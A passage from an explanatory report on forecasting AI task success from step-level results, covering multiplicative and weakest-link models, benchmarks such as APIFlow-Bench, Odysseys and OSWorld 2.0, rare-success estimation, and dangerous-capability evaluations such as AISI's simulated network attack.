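Some of the failures may occur at a later step than planning, when a model has to turn the information it holds into an answer. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the models' internal activations whether a proposed answer was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models' own judgments.

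### Long chains of web requests

Programs exchange data through interfaces called APIs. A model that uses them may have to renew an expired login, correct a rejected request and pass an identifier from one request to the next. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tests this work in 13 simulated environments, most with a storyline of 20 segments. Each segment is also a separate task, so the researchers could compare success on single segments with success on chains of segments. They ran 19 models five times on every task.

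GPT-5.5 succeeded on 94.9% of the separate tasks. If it succeeded on each segment independently at that rate, it would complete 35% of the 20-segment chains. It completed 72.7%, with a 90% interval from 45.5% to 90.9%. The interval is wide because there are only 11 full-length environments, but it excludes 35%. In two of those environments, no model completed the 20-segment chain. Without these two, GPT-5.5 completed 88.9%.

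The pattern was the same for all 19 models together. On the nine remaining environments, multiplying the segment success rates predicts that models would complete 41.4% of the 20-segment chains, but they completed 74.4%. Wan and colleagues calculated the product separately for each model and environment, which avoids most of the error that comes from averaging easy and hard cases before multiplying. For two-segment chains, the prediction (84.3%) and the result (84.4%) were almost identical, although large differences in individual environments cancelled out.

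Wan and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which is how the chains are graded. To pass a chain, a model has to get the final answer and final state right, plus any earlier results they depend on. It doesn't have to complete every segment, and few segments depend on earlier ones. Successful runs on the nine environments typically made only 14 requests or other actions for 20 segments, so many segments are not required steps. If only six segments were required and each succeeded independently 94.9% of the time, GPT-5.5 would complete 73% of the chains, almost exactly the observed rate.

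The two environments that no model completed lend some support to this explanation, because their graders did check steps in the middle of the chain. But the short instruction the models received didn't mention those steps. A reference solution passes the grader, so the chains can be completed, but Wan and colleagues leave open whether the models failed because of the instruction or because the chains were too hard.

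Their other explanation is that success at different segments is correlated. A model that handles the early part of an environment tends to handle the later part too, so failures overlap and the product of the segment success rates underestimates the overall success rate. The comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from overlapping failures and how much from the grading.

Of the 219 failed runs on the nine environments, 169 got every state check right and failed only in the final answer, for example by leaving out a field. Two environments, where models completed 4.2% and 17.9% of the chains, accounted for 167 of these. In the other seven, models completed 92.5% of the chains, about the same as the 92.9% average for separate tasks.

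In those two environments, the final answer was the limiting step. In the harder one, the models made 95 attempts, of which four succeeded and 90 failed only at the final answer. The final answer's success rate was therefore 4.3% among runs that got everything else right, and the end-to-end success rate was 4.2%. Because this is a weakest-link task, it can't be used to tell the two rules apart.

Testing the minimum rule across all the chains requires comparing each chain's result with the lowest success rate among its segments. Wan and colleagues compare their results only with the product of those rates. Anyone could calculate the lowest rates from the public transcripts, but five runs per model and segment are too few to do so reliably. If all 20 segments had a true success rate of 94.9%, there would still be a 99.5% chance that at least one segment failed in one or more of its five runs,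 making the lowest measured rate 80% or less. Pooling all 19 models gives 95 runs per segment and reduces this error, but it mixes models that may have different limiting steps.

### Many instructions at once

A prompt can also give many instructions for one piece of text, such as to write three paragraphs, include certain words and avoid a particular letter. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on prompts with one to twelve instructions from a set of 36 types. A program checked each instruction in every response, so the study measures success on each step and on the whole task from the same responses.

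In Vasileva's tests, models given one instruction followed it 70.7% of the time. Given eight, they followed 40.7% of the individual instructions, but they followed all eight in only 5.7% of responses. Vasileva compares success on whole prompts with a baseline that multiplies the average success rates of the instructions they contain, and concludes that failures are nearly independent and that small failure rates compound.

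The baseline doesn't fit even prompts with one instruction. For these prompts, following the whole prompt means following that one instruction, so the observed rate should match the baseline, but it was 26.4 points higher. The averages in the baseline seem to include prompts with more instructions, where models follow each instruction less often. This makes the baseline too low for short prompts and too high for long ones.

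| Instructions | Followed all of them | Baseline | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.7% | 44.3% | 26.4 points | 1.6 |
| 8 | 5.7% | about 1.7% | about 4 points | 3–4 |
| 12 | 1.4% | about 0.4% | 1.0 point | 3–4 |

The gap between the results and the baseline shrinks in percentage points because both approach zero, but it grows in relative terms. With twelve instructions, success was three to four times the baseline, and the gap would be larger if the baseline used the lower success rates for prompts of that length.

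Vasileva also measured how often models fail pairs of instructions together. The average correlation was only 0.067, and correlations were strongest between instructions that depend on the same feature of the text, such as the number of sentences. But even weak correlations between pairs can greatly change how often models follow every instruction in a long list. Suppose models follow each of twelve instructions half the time. If the instructions are independent, models follow all twelve in 0.02% of responses. Now suppose 6.3% of responses follow everything, and the rest follow each instruction independently 46.6% of the time. Models still follow each instruction half the time, and the correlation between any two is about 0.07, but they follow all twelve more than 250 times as often.

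Some failures clearly had a shared cause. DeepSeek V4 Pro left out the required markers around its final answer in about 27% of responses. In those cases, the checking program scored the model's reasoning along with its answer, and all the instructions tended to fail together. When the limit on response length was raised, the same model fell below 50% success at five instructions instead of three.

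A steep fall can also come from a few instructions that a model can't follow at all. Grok 4.1 almost never followed seven of the 36 instruction types, even when a prompt contained no other instruction. One of the seven asks for an exact number of characters. If a model always failed these seven and always followed the other 29, and every combination were equally likely, it would succeed on 81% of prompts with one instruction, 40% with four, 14% with eight and 4% with twelve. It would fail only when a prompt contained at least one of the seven, even though the curve would look like an accumulation of small errors. Wan and colleagues explain the effect of chain length in a similar way, since a longer chain is more likely to include the segment that breaks the run.

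Retries give some evidence that failures are concentrated in particular prompts. When Vasileva let three models try each prompt five times, success rates rose only about two-fifths as much as they would have if the tries were independent. The same prompts tended to fail repeatedly, as they would if one instruction in each were blocking success. Retries would help more with prompts that had several moderately hard instructions.

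Instructions were also harder to follow when combined. GPT-5.5 followed 98.4% of instructions given alone. Multiplying that rate across seven instructions predicts that it would follow all of them 89% of the time, but the observed rate was below 50%. Success rates measured within longer prompts give better predictions, though they underestimate success. With six instructions, GPT-5.5 followed each one 85.8% of the time on average, which predicts a 40% chance of following all six. The observed rate was at least 50%.

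Llama 3.1 is the only model generation in the study with two published sizes, and the larger model did only slightly better. Across all prompt lengths, the 70-billion-parameter model followed every instruction 11.6% of the time, compared with 12.4% for the 405-billion-parameter model. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 39.4% of the time and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 24.1%, but Google has not published their parameter counts.

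### Which tasks fit which rule?

The multiplicative rule suits tasks with many requirements of similar difficulty and few shared causes of failure. Prompts with many instructions come closest to this, provided the success rates are measured on prompts of the same length. Even then, the product is more likely to underestimate the overall success rate than overestimate it, because some responses get everything right and others get almost everything wrong.

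The weakest-link account suits tasks in which models do much worse on one part than on the rest, such as API chains where the final answer is nearly always wrong, or planning questions that depend on a skill that hardly improves with scale. A task's length alone doesn't determine whether the weakest-link or accumulated-error account applies, because a chain with 20 segments may have only a few required steps, and a single instruction may be harder than eleven others combined.

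Success rates from separate tests are a poor basis for predicting overall success, whether by the weakest step or by accumulated errors. For GPT-5.5, multiplying these rates predicted about half the actual success rate on API chains, but nearly twice the actual rate or more on prompts with seven instructions. Many segments of the chains turned out not to be required, and failures may have overlapped. Each instruction added to a prompt made the others harder to follow.

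The minimum rule has little support among steps of similar difficulty. It can hold there only if the steps fail on the same attempts, and the clearest shared failures in these studies came from faults such as missing answer markers, rather than from lacking a skill that several steps required.

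## When does a score near zero hide progress?

A model that scores zero on a task may still be getting closer to completing it. Its successes may be too rare for a small test to catch, or it may have the right skill but give its answer in the wrong format. A limit on the number of actions may end its attempts too soon. It may also get further than older models without finishing. In all these cases, a forecast based on the score alone will be too low, but each case needs a different correction. Worked examples without a named source are new calculations.

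### Successes too rare for the test

A model with a success rate of 3% scores zero on 100 independent attempts about 5% of the time, and a model with a much lower rate nearly always does. Success rates this low can grow to very different values as the models are scaled up. On a power-law step with an exponent of 1, a tenfold increase in model size divides the error term by ten, which turns a success rate of p into p^(1/10).

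| Success rate now | Chance of scoring zero on 100 attempts | Success rate of a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 32% |
| 1 in 10 billion | almost 100% | 10% |

Hu and colleagues developed a method called PassUntil to measure such low rates. It samples answers to a question one at a time, checks each one, and stops after r correct answers or at a limit such as 100,000 samples. If the r-th correct answer comes on the K-th sample, the estimated success rate is r/K. In a first trial with four small public models, most questions in two BIG-Bench tasks got at least one correct answer within 10,000 samples.

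Sampling stopped after only one or two correct answers (r = 1 or 2) to save computing time. This makes the estimates too high on average, because a lucky early success raises the estimate more than an unlucky delay lowers it. If the true rate is 0.1%, the estimates average 0.69% with r = 1 and about 0.2% with r = 2. With r = 1, the bias is proportionally larger for rarer successes, so it can make small models look better than they are and growth with scale look slower. Estimating the rate as (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead, where K is the number of samples drawn, removes the bias if r is at least 2.

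Hu and colleagues then used models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the results of one with 2.4 billion. They first fitted the power law to the average success rate on each test. Next they fitted a separate curve to each question, because easy questions approach 100% while hard ones stay near zero. Some questions were too hard for the small models to give usable success rates. For these questions, the researchers predicted the larger model's loss on the correct answer and converted it into a success rate, using the relationship between loss and success on easier questions.

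| Test | Observed | Predicted from averages | Predicted question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first model series | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, second model series | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The first question-by-question prediction, the most accurate of the four, was off by only 0.05% of the observed value, but the one for Emoji Movie was 19% too high. The extrapolation was also short, since the larger model has only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest one in the fit. Still, a test of 100 attempts at Emoji Movie would have had about a three in four chance of recording no successes, so the method predicted a success rate that an ordinary test would probably have missed.

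These were small models from 2023, and Hu and colleagues did not try to predict performance on any of the tasks where they found accelerating growth. On three of the eight pattern tasks, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded, even with 100,000 samples per question.

PassUntil also needs a task that a model can't pass by guessing. On a four-option question, a random guess is right 25% of the time, which hides any small improvement. Even in Emoji Movie, films whose titles are common words, such as "It", had to be removed because a model could produce them by accident.

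### An answer format the model can't use

On a multiple-choice test, a model has to know the answer and also choose the letter that stands for it. Small models are strongly biased towards the letter A, as Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt note in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025). A model that always chooses A scores about 25% on four-option questions even if it knows 60% of the answers. Its score stays at chance while its knowledge improves, because choosing the letter is the limiting step.

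Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They further trained the models from before November 2023 on multiple-choice questions and measured how much training compute a model needed before its accuracy on MMLU rose above chance.

| Practice questions | Training compute at which accuracy takes off |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs |
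| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs |

With practice, accuracy began to rise in models trained with about a twentieth as much compute. The rise also became more regular. A straight-line fit of accuracy against the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation before practice and 95% after 64,000 questions. The questions came from other multiple-choice tests, so the models weren't just memorising MMLU's answers, although they may have picked up some general knowledge.

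Changing the question format without training the models on it gives more direct evidence. In a *cloze* test, the prompt doesn't list the answer options. The tester compares the probabilities the model gives to the text of each possible answer and takes the most probable one. On MMLU, cloze scores rose more smoothly with scale than multiple-choice scores. On two other tests, ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense), newer and older models trained with equal compute did about equally well in cloze form. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues turned the same questions into multiple choice, the newer models were 11 to 12 points ahead. That lead nearly disappeared once all the models had been trained on the format.

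On MMLU, performance still improved sharply at a certain scale when measured with the Brier score, a continuous measure of how far a model's probabilities for the options are from the right answer. Changing the score, as Schaeffer and colleagues propose, doesn't remove the jump here because a model that can't use the answer letters also puts its probabilities on the wrong ones.

Developers can remove a format obstacle without making models larger. For the same training compute, models from after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. A forecast based on compute and the older models' scores would have been too low for the newer models. Their developers had probably included more tasks like those in the benchmarks in training, since both gaps shrank to half a point once all the models had trained on such tasks.

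The GSM8K result is weaker evidence about format because the models practiced for that test on about 600,000 mathematics problems. This practice could easily have taught them mathematics as well as how to present an answer.

A model also learns to handle different question formats at different times within one training run. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracks when a model can produce known facts in several formats. The model could complete a sentence after 70,000 updates, answer an open question after 85,000, and answer a multiple-choice question after 99,000. It could answer negated multiple-choice questions only after 868,000, so a tester who used only those would have seen no progress for most of the run. These delays were measured over training time and could be quite different across model sizes.

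### Forecasting the take-off by fine-tuning

Training models further on examples of a task, called fine-tuning, can also help predict when larger models will manage the task without it. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models that still scored at chance. The more examples they used, the weaker a model could be and still rise above chance. They extrapolated this trend back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to estimate how capable a model must be to rise above chance without fine-tuning.

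They measured a model's strength by its loss L on ordinary text, because models of different sizes with the same loss performed similarly. They described accuracy by

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

so accuracy stays at the floor B until the loss falls to E, and then rises in a straight line with slope A. The take-off point E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

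The constants k, α and C come from fitting the results of many fine-tuning runs.

Snell and colleagues fitted these formulas to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, then checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of the true take-off point (a nat is a unit of loss). They also left out the strongest checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked.

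| Test | What it covers | Compute at take-off, relative to the strongest model needed for the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 1.9 times |

On GSM8K, the method failed at one point between two successes, so the fourfold lead is not entirely reliable. It is also much shorter than the thousandfold lead that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 on tasks that smaller models could already sometimes solve.

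Snell and colleagues made one forecast for a harder test, the APPS programming problems. Meta's Llama 2 models solved 0.04% of them at 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.16% at 70 billion. They predicted the take-off at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger Llama 2 model to check this against. The predicted take-off was about 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model, and at that scale an error of 0.1 nats could make the predicted model size wrong by a factor of two to three.

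They don't know whether fine-tuning brings out a skill the model already has or speeds up the learning of a new one. They also doubt that it will work as well for agents that have to combine many skills. In a weakest-link task, fine-tuning should help only as much as it improves the limiting step. Fine-tuning on that step alone might therefore give an earlier warning than fine-tuning on the whole task, but they tested only whole benchmarks.

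### A limit on the number of actions

Models fail some tasks because the test ends before they finish. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 200 long tasks on the live web, such as finding ten suitable surgeons in New York and listing them in a spreadsheet. Each task has 3 to 12 requirements, which a language model judges one by one. A task counts as complete only if the tested model meets all of them.

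With up to 100 actions per task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of the tasks. With a limit of 200, it completed 76.5%.

| Actions allowed | Tasks that Opus 4.6 completed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 44.5% |
| 120 | 50.5% |
| 150 | 59.5% |
| 180 | 67.0% |
| 200 | 76.5% |

Even the simplest tasks took about 15 actions. Below that limit, every model would have scored close to zero, however capable it was.

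A tester can check how much a limit matters by counting the attempts that reach it. Opus 4.6 used all 100 actions on 39% of tasks. If all of these attempts had eventually succeeded, the completion rate would have been at most 83.5%, so the rate without the limit was probably between 44.5% and 83.5%. At 200 actions, 14.5% of attempts still reached the limit. Jang and colleagues calculate that completion could not exceed 86% even if all of these eventually succeeded.

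Opus 4.6's score on 76 hard tasks rose from about 10% to 64.5% when the action limit doubled, but Qwen-3.5-9B, a weaker open model with 9 billion parameters, completed one task under either limit. Only 10.5% of Qwen's attempts used all 200 actions, and it often switched between browser tabs without meeting any requirement, so its near-zero score mostly reflected a lack of ability.

A limit on the number of actions can also make the last step the weakest link. Opus 4.6 often kept gathering information and ran out of actions before writing the document the user wanted. On the 109 hardest tasks, it met 53% of the requirements on average within 100 actions but completed only 11% of the tasks. Doubling the limit to 200 didn't always help. In one attempt to plan a birthday weekend, the model used 140 actions to compare hotel prices and still hadn't written the summary after 200.

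### More steps completed, and then the whole task

The success rate on a long task can rise from zero to a substantial level while the average number of completed steps rises only moderately. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports such a case. The test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours to complete.

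Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. A forecaster who looked only at completions would have seen only zeros until Mythos Preview, although Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway.

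Ten attempts per model are too few to measure the size of the jump. A model with a true completion rate of 26% would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, so Opus 4.6 may have been able to finish occasionally. If Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview had been equally capable, all three completions would have come from Mythos Preview by chance about 11% of the time.

The two blog posts give average step counts but no success rates for individual steps, so they don't identify a limiting step. Very different patterns of success rates can produce the reported averages of 16 and 22 steps, as the first two rows of the table below show. In the first row, all 32 steps are equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure. In the second, the 17th step is hard and the others never fail.

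| | Opus 4.6 finishes | Mythos Preview finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 32 equally hard steps | 22% | 46% |
| One hard step, in 17th place | 0% | 38% |
| Observed | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

One hard step explains the results slightly better than equally hard steps do. The seven attempts that Mythos Preview failed to finish also averaged only about 18 steps, barely more than Opus 4.6 managed. But if all the steps were equally hard, Opus 4.6 would still fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time. These results therefore can't settle which explanation is right, though success rates for each step could.

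The first version of Mythos Preview never finished AISI's second simulation, which focuses on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office-network sections, so its failure provided little evidence about the skill the simulation was designed to test. The later checkpoint finished 3 of 10 attempts.

Token limits can also lower scores in these tests. Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. For a separate set of shorter tasks, AISI sets a limit of 2.5 million tokens to keep its results comparable over time, and acknowledges that this understates what models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under that limit, and all six on every attempt without it.

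### Estimates from milestones

Sampling until a model succeeds is practical for short programs but expensive for long tasks. An Odysseys attempt with 100 actions takes Opus 4.6 about half an hour and costs about $2.50. Reaching PassUntil's limit of 100,000 samples would therefore take about 50,000 hours of running time and cost about $250,000 for a single task.

Phuong and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to test, with fewer resources, whether an agent could complete a dangerous task. As Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) explain in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, the tester divides the task into milestones, sets up the situation at the start of each one, and runs the agent from there a few times. Multiplying the milestone success rates gives an estimate of how often the agent would complete the whole task.

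If an agent passes each of four milestones 10% of the time, it completes the task about once in 10,000 attempts. Testing each milestone separately 30 times, for 120 runs in all, gives an 84% chance of seeing at least one success at every milestone. Separate testing reduces the number of runs much less in a weakest-link task. If the agent passes three milestones 90% of the time and one 1% of the time, it completes the task about once in 137 attempts, and a tester still needs about 100 runs at the hard milestone to see one success. The tester can, however, use the milestone runs to identify the hard milestone, and these runs are shorter than full attempts.

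Højmark and colleagues (2024) found that the milestone method can underestimate how often agents succeed, possibly because failures at different milestones share a cause, which makes the product of their success rates too low. An agent may also know a route to the goal that skips a milestone, so its failures at that milestone lower the estimate without affecting the real task. Prepared situations can make the estimate too high or too low, because they may be easier or harder than the ones the agent would have reached itself.

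Often every milestone run fails, so the product is zero. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate what such a record can rule out. In their example, an agent fails all ten runs at each of four milestones. They work out how many tries it can have before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence, counting each try at a single milestone separately. The result is at least 169 tries if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps the milestones it has passed.

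If the agent's true success rate at each milestone is 8.8%, there is still a 2.5% chance that all forty runs fail. Given 50 tries, that agent has less than a 0.3% chance of completing the task if each failure sends it back to the start, but about a 65% chance if it keeps its progress. Scores of zero can therefore hide a serious risk when users save an agent's work and let it try again.

The calculation also assumes that the agent's chances in real use never exceed those in the prepared situations. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the milestone runs don't test this assumption.

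### What step tests can reveal before the first full success

When one hard step remains, testing it alone can give a usable forecast while full attempts still fail. Suppose that nine routine steps in the bug example each succeed 99% of the time, and that the diagnosis succeeds 0.1% of the time in one model and 1% in a model twice as large. If each model made twenty full attempts, all forty would fail about 82% of the time. Five thousand attempts per model at the diagnosis alone would produce about 5 successes in the smaller model and 50 in the larger one.

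If the diagnosis follows the power law, these rates imply that a model 16 times the size of the smaller one would succeed at the diagnosis 26% of the time and fix the bug 23% of the time. The forecast is sensitive to luck because the smaller model has so few successes. With 2 successes instead of 5, the predicted rate for the diagnosis would be 39%, and with 10 it would be 15%. Even the 15% forecast would give a clear warning, which twenty failed attempts would not have done.

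If several steps are still hard, the tester also has to know whether they fail on the same attempts. Running the model on pairs of consecutive steps would help show this.

Step tests can't reveal a failure at a step that nobody has listed. A tester who measured only how well Opus 4.6 gathers information for the Odysseys tasks would have missed its tendency to never start the document.

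## When does passing most steps, or one hard step, overstate progress?

A forecast will be too high if it is based on results that improve faster than a model's chance of finishing the task. A model may get most of the parts right and still rarely finish. Once it has mastered the hardest step, another step that improves more slowly may keep it from finishing. It may manage every step separately but fail to combine them, or improve mainly at steps that were never the obstacle. Each of these errors needs a different check. Figures without a named source are new calculations.

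### High partial credit, few finished tasks

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 computer tasks, reports both partial credit and end-to-end success for the same models on the same tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the model files an expense claim using a policy document, emailed receipts and bank records, and has to revise it when a new email arrives. Tasks have 27 checkpoints on average, which test the final state of the files and websites. Epoch AI explains that both scores are based on these checkpoints.

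The best model in the paper, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% partial credit but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Later models have scored higher on both measures.

| Model | Partial credit | Tasks completed | Partial credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9% | 18.2% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | 43% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 53.3% | 21.2% | 41% |
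| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1% | 28.1% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | 34.7% | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | 62% |

The scores for GPT-5.5 and the two Opus 4 models come from *OSWorld 2.0*, and those for Qwen-CUA-Max come from its developers' report, *Qwen-CUA* (2026). The scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 are listed in *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which took most of its comparison figures from developers' own publications. The Fable 5.1 scores appear on Steel.dev's leaderboard, which notes that Anthropic modified both the tasks and the grading. The later scores are therefore only roughly comparable with the earlier ones.

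Reading partial credit as the chance of finishing a task would overestimate that chance about two- to fourfold. The last column shows that most failures weren't near misses. Completed tasks earn full credit, so Opus 4.8 must have averaged only 43% on the tasks it didn't complete. A model with 43% of the credit usually has much more than one step left, although *OSWorld 2.0* describes full completion as the hard "last mile".

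Partial credit can also exaggerate improvement. Zhu and colleagues let an agent practise with the software before the test and keep notes on what it learned. On 82 OSWorld 2.0 tasks, practice raised the agent's partial credit from 72.0% to 79.0%, which cut the missing credit by a quarter. But completed tasks rose from 31 to 35, which cut unfinished tasks by only 8%.

But partial credit doesn't always overstate progress. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces results from WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that mix graphical programs with the command line. Three OpenAI models ran in the same agent program, OpenClaw.

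| Model | Mean score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-codex | 0.456 | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.465 | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.466 | 33.3% |

The mean score barely changed, while the completion rate nearly doubled. Someone who tracked only the mean score would have missed the improvement.

Partial credit also doesn't reliably show which model finishes more tasks. According to Steel.dev, an agent from the company Simular earned 73.0% partial credit on OSWorld 2.0 and completed 28.25% of the tasks. Opus 5 earned slightly less partial credit but completed 34.7%, although the two may have run under different conditions.

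Developers often report only partial credit. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra's OSWorld 2.0 score as 72.6%, which is partial credit, and Zhu and colleagues found no published completion rate for it. In November 2026, OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work. The reported lead of 5.5 points was also in partial credit, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A forecaster can't tell from that lead how many more assignments the leading model finishes.

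The simplest check is to extrapolate the completion rate itself, separately for short and long tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed a task that takes more than 163 minutes, although partial credit stayed high on the longest tasks. An average over all lengths would poorly predict completion rates on the long ones.

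Testers can still use the checkpoints to find what blocks completion by counting how often each one is the only checkpoint that fails. If 10 of 108 attempts failed only because the model never submitted a form, fixing that step would raise the completion rate by about 9 points. When an attempt fails several checkpoints, fixing only one of them doesn't raise the completion rate. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) tracks attempts more closely, with more than 2,800 subgoals in over 300 tasks. Each subgoal depends on earlier ones, so testers can use the scores to see where an attempt first went wrong.

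### A slower step behind the hardest one

Even a forecast based on completed tasks can be too high, because the step that limits small models may not be the one that limits large models. Suppose that a task has two independent steps and that its success rate P depends on model size N as

−ln P = 10/N + 0.5/N^0.2

The term 10/N represents a step that almost always fails in the smallest model but improves quickly, while the other term represents a step that starts much easier but improves slowly. A forecaster who has tested models of size 1 and 10 can plot ln(−ln P) against ln N and extend a straight line through the two points.

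| Relative model size | Actual success | Forecast from the two smallest models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | used for the forecast |
| 10 | 27% | used for the forecast |
| 100 | 74% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 99.7% |

At size 10,000, the forecast success rate is less than 8 percentage points too high, but the forecast understates failures about thirtyfold. The user would expect one failure in about 390 attempts and get one in 13. If nobody supervises the task, that difference could determine whether the model is usable.

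The slow step contributes 5% of the error term at size 1 and 24% at size 10. It overtakes the fast step at about size 42, and at size 10,000 it accounts for almost all remaining failures. Hu and colleagues proved this slowdown for independent power-law steps. The planning skill that hardly improved with scale in Huang and colleagues' tests would be a more extreme case, with an exponent close to zero.

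A third model, of size 100, would reveal the bend, since the line predicts a success rate of 85% there and the true rate is 74%. A new line through the models of size 10 and 100 only partly corrects the forecast. It predicts 98.5% at size 10,000, which still understates failures fivefold, because the fast step caused many of the failures at size 10.

Measuring the slow step on its own works better. Full attempts with the smallest model give almost no data on it, because that model passes the fast step only about once in 22,000 tries. If the tester starts each run with the fast step already done, the slow step succeeds 61% of the time at size 1 and 73% at size 10. Extending each step's line separately and multiplying the results gives the correct 92%.

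These measurements have to be precise. With 100 runs per model, ordinary sampling errors (one standard error in each rate, in opposite directions) could put the forecast for the slow step anywhere from 76% to 98%. With 10,000 runs, the range narrows to 91% to 93%. Even the rough forecast is useful, because it indicates that this step improves slowly and that 99.7% is unlikely.

*OSWorld 2.0* records which difficulties a model has actually faced. It identifies ten kinds of challenge, such as conflicting sources or information that changes during the task, and uses them to label three models' attempts. A challenge is "handled" if the model reaches it and deals with it, "blocked" if the model reaches it and fails because of it, and "untested" if the model never gets that far, fails for an unrelated reason or finds a way around it. An untested challenge could be a second limiting step, so a forecaster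 should not assume that the model can manage it.

### Knowing the parts but not combining them

A forecaster can measure every listed step correctly and still leave out the step of combining them, which Liu and colleagues identified as a possible bottleneck. Other researchers have studied this step with *two-hop questions*, which require combining two facts. To answer "When was the author of *Dune* born?", a model has to recall that Frank Herbert wrote *Dune* and that he was born in 1920.

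*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) tested Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters on sentences that require identifying a person or thing from a description (the first hop) and then recalling a fact about it (the second). The models had to complete the sentences without writing down any reasoning. For the first hop, the researchers changed the description in the prompt and measured whether the right description increased the model's internal recall of the person or thing. For the second, they checked whether stronger recall made the model's answer more consistent with its answer when the prompt used the name directly. The first hop improved clearly with model size, but the second showed no such trend. A forecast of two-hop reasoning based on the first hop alone would therefore have been too high.

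The order of a network's layers may explain part of the difficulty. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) examined Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia models and found that they resolve the first hop in the early layers. Information passes through the layers in one direction, so a model that has identified Herbert can use only the later layers to find his birth year. If that knowledge is stored in earlier layers, the model can't use it.

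In 2022, Press and colleagues found that GPT-3 models often failed two-hop questions even when they could answer both halves separately. They called this the *compositionality gap*. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirmed the gap on a larger set of tasks in newer models, including some from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. One task was to add 100 to a number and double the result, and another was to give the birth year of a book's author.

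That paper defines the gap as the share of all examples on which the model gets both halves right but the combination wrong. This definition can mislead anyone comparing models of different sizes, for example if each model combines facts successfully half the time when it knows both.

| | Knows both facts | Answers the two-hop question | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 40% | 20% | 20% |
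| Larger model | 80% | 40% | 40% |

The gap doubles although the larger model is no worse at combining facts. To measure only how well a model combines facts, a tester should divide the gap by the share of examples on which the model knows both facts, which gives 50% for both models. Someone who assumed that a model can use whatever it knows would predict 80% for the larger model in the table, twice the true rate.

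Written reasoning should remove this obstacle for simple questions. Once a model has written "Frank Herbert", it can process the name from the first layer onwards, and the remaining question has only one hop. The 2025 tests don't show how well this works, because they gave models examples containing only inputs and final answers, then asked for the next answer directly.

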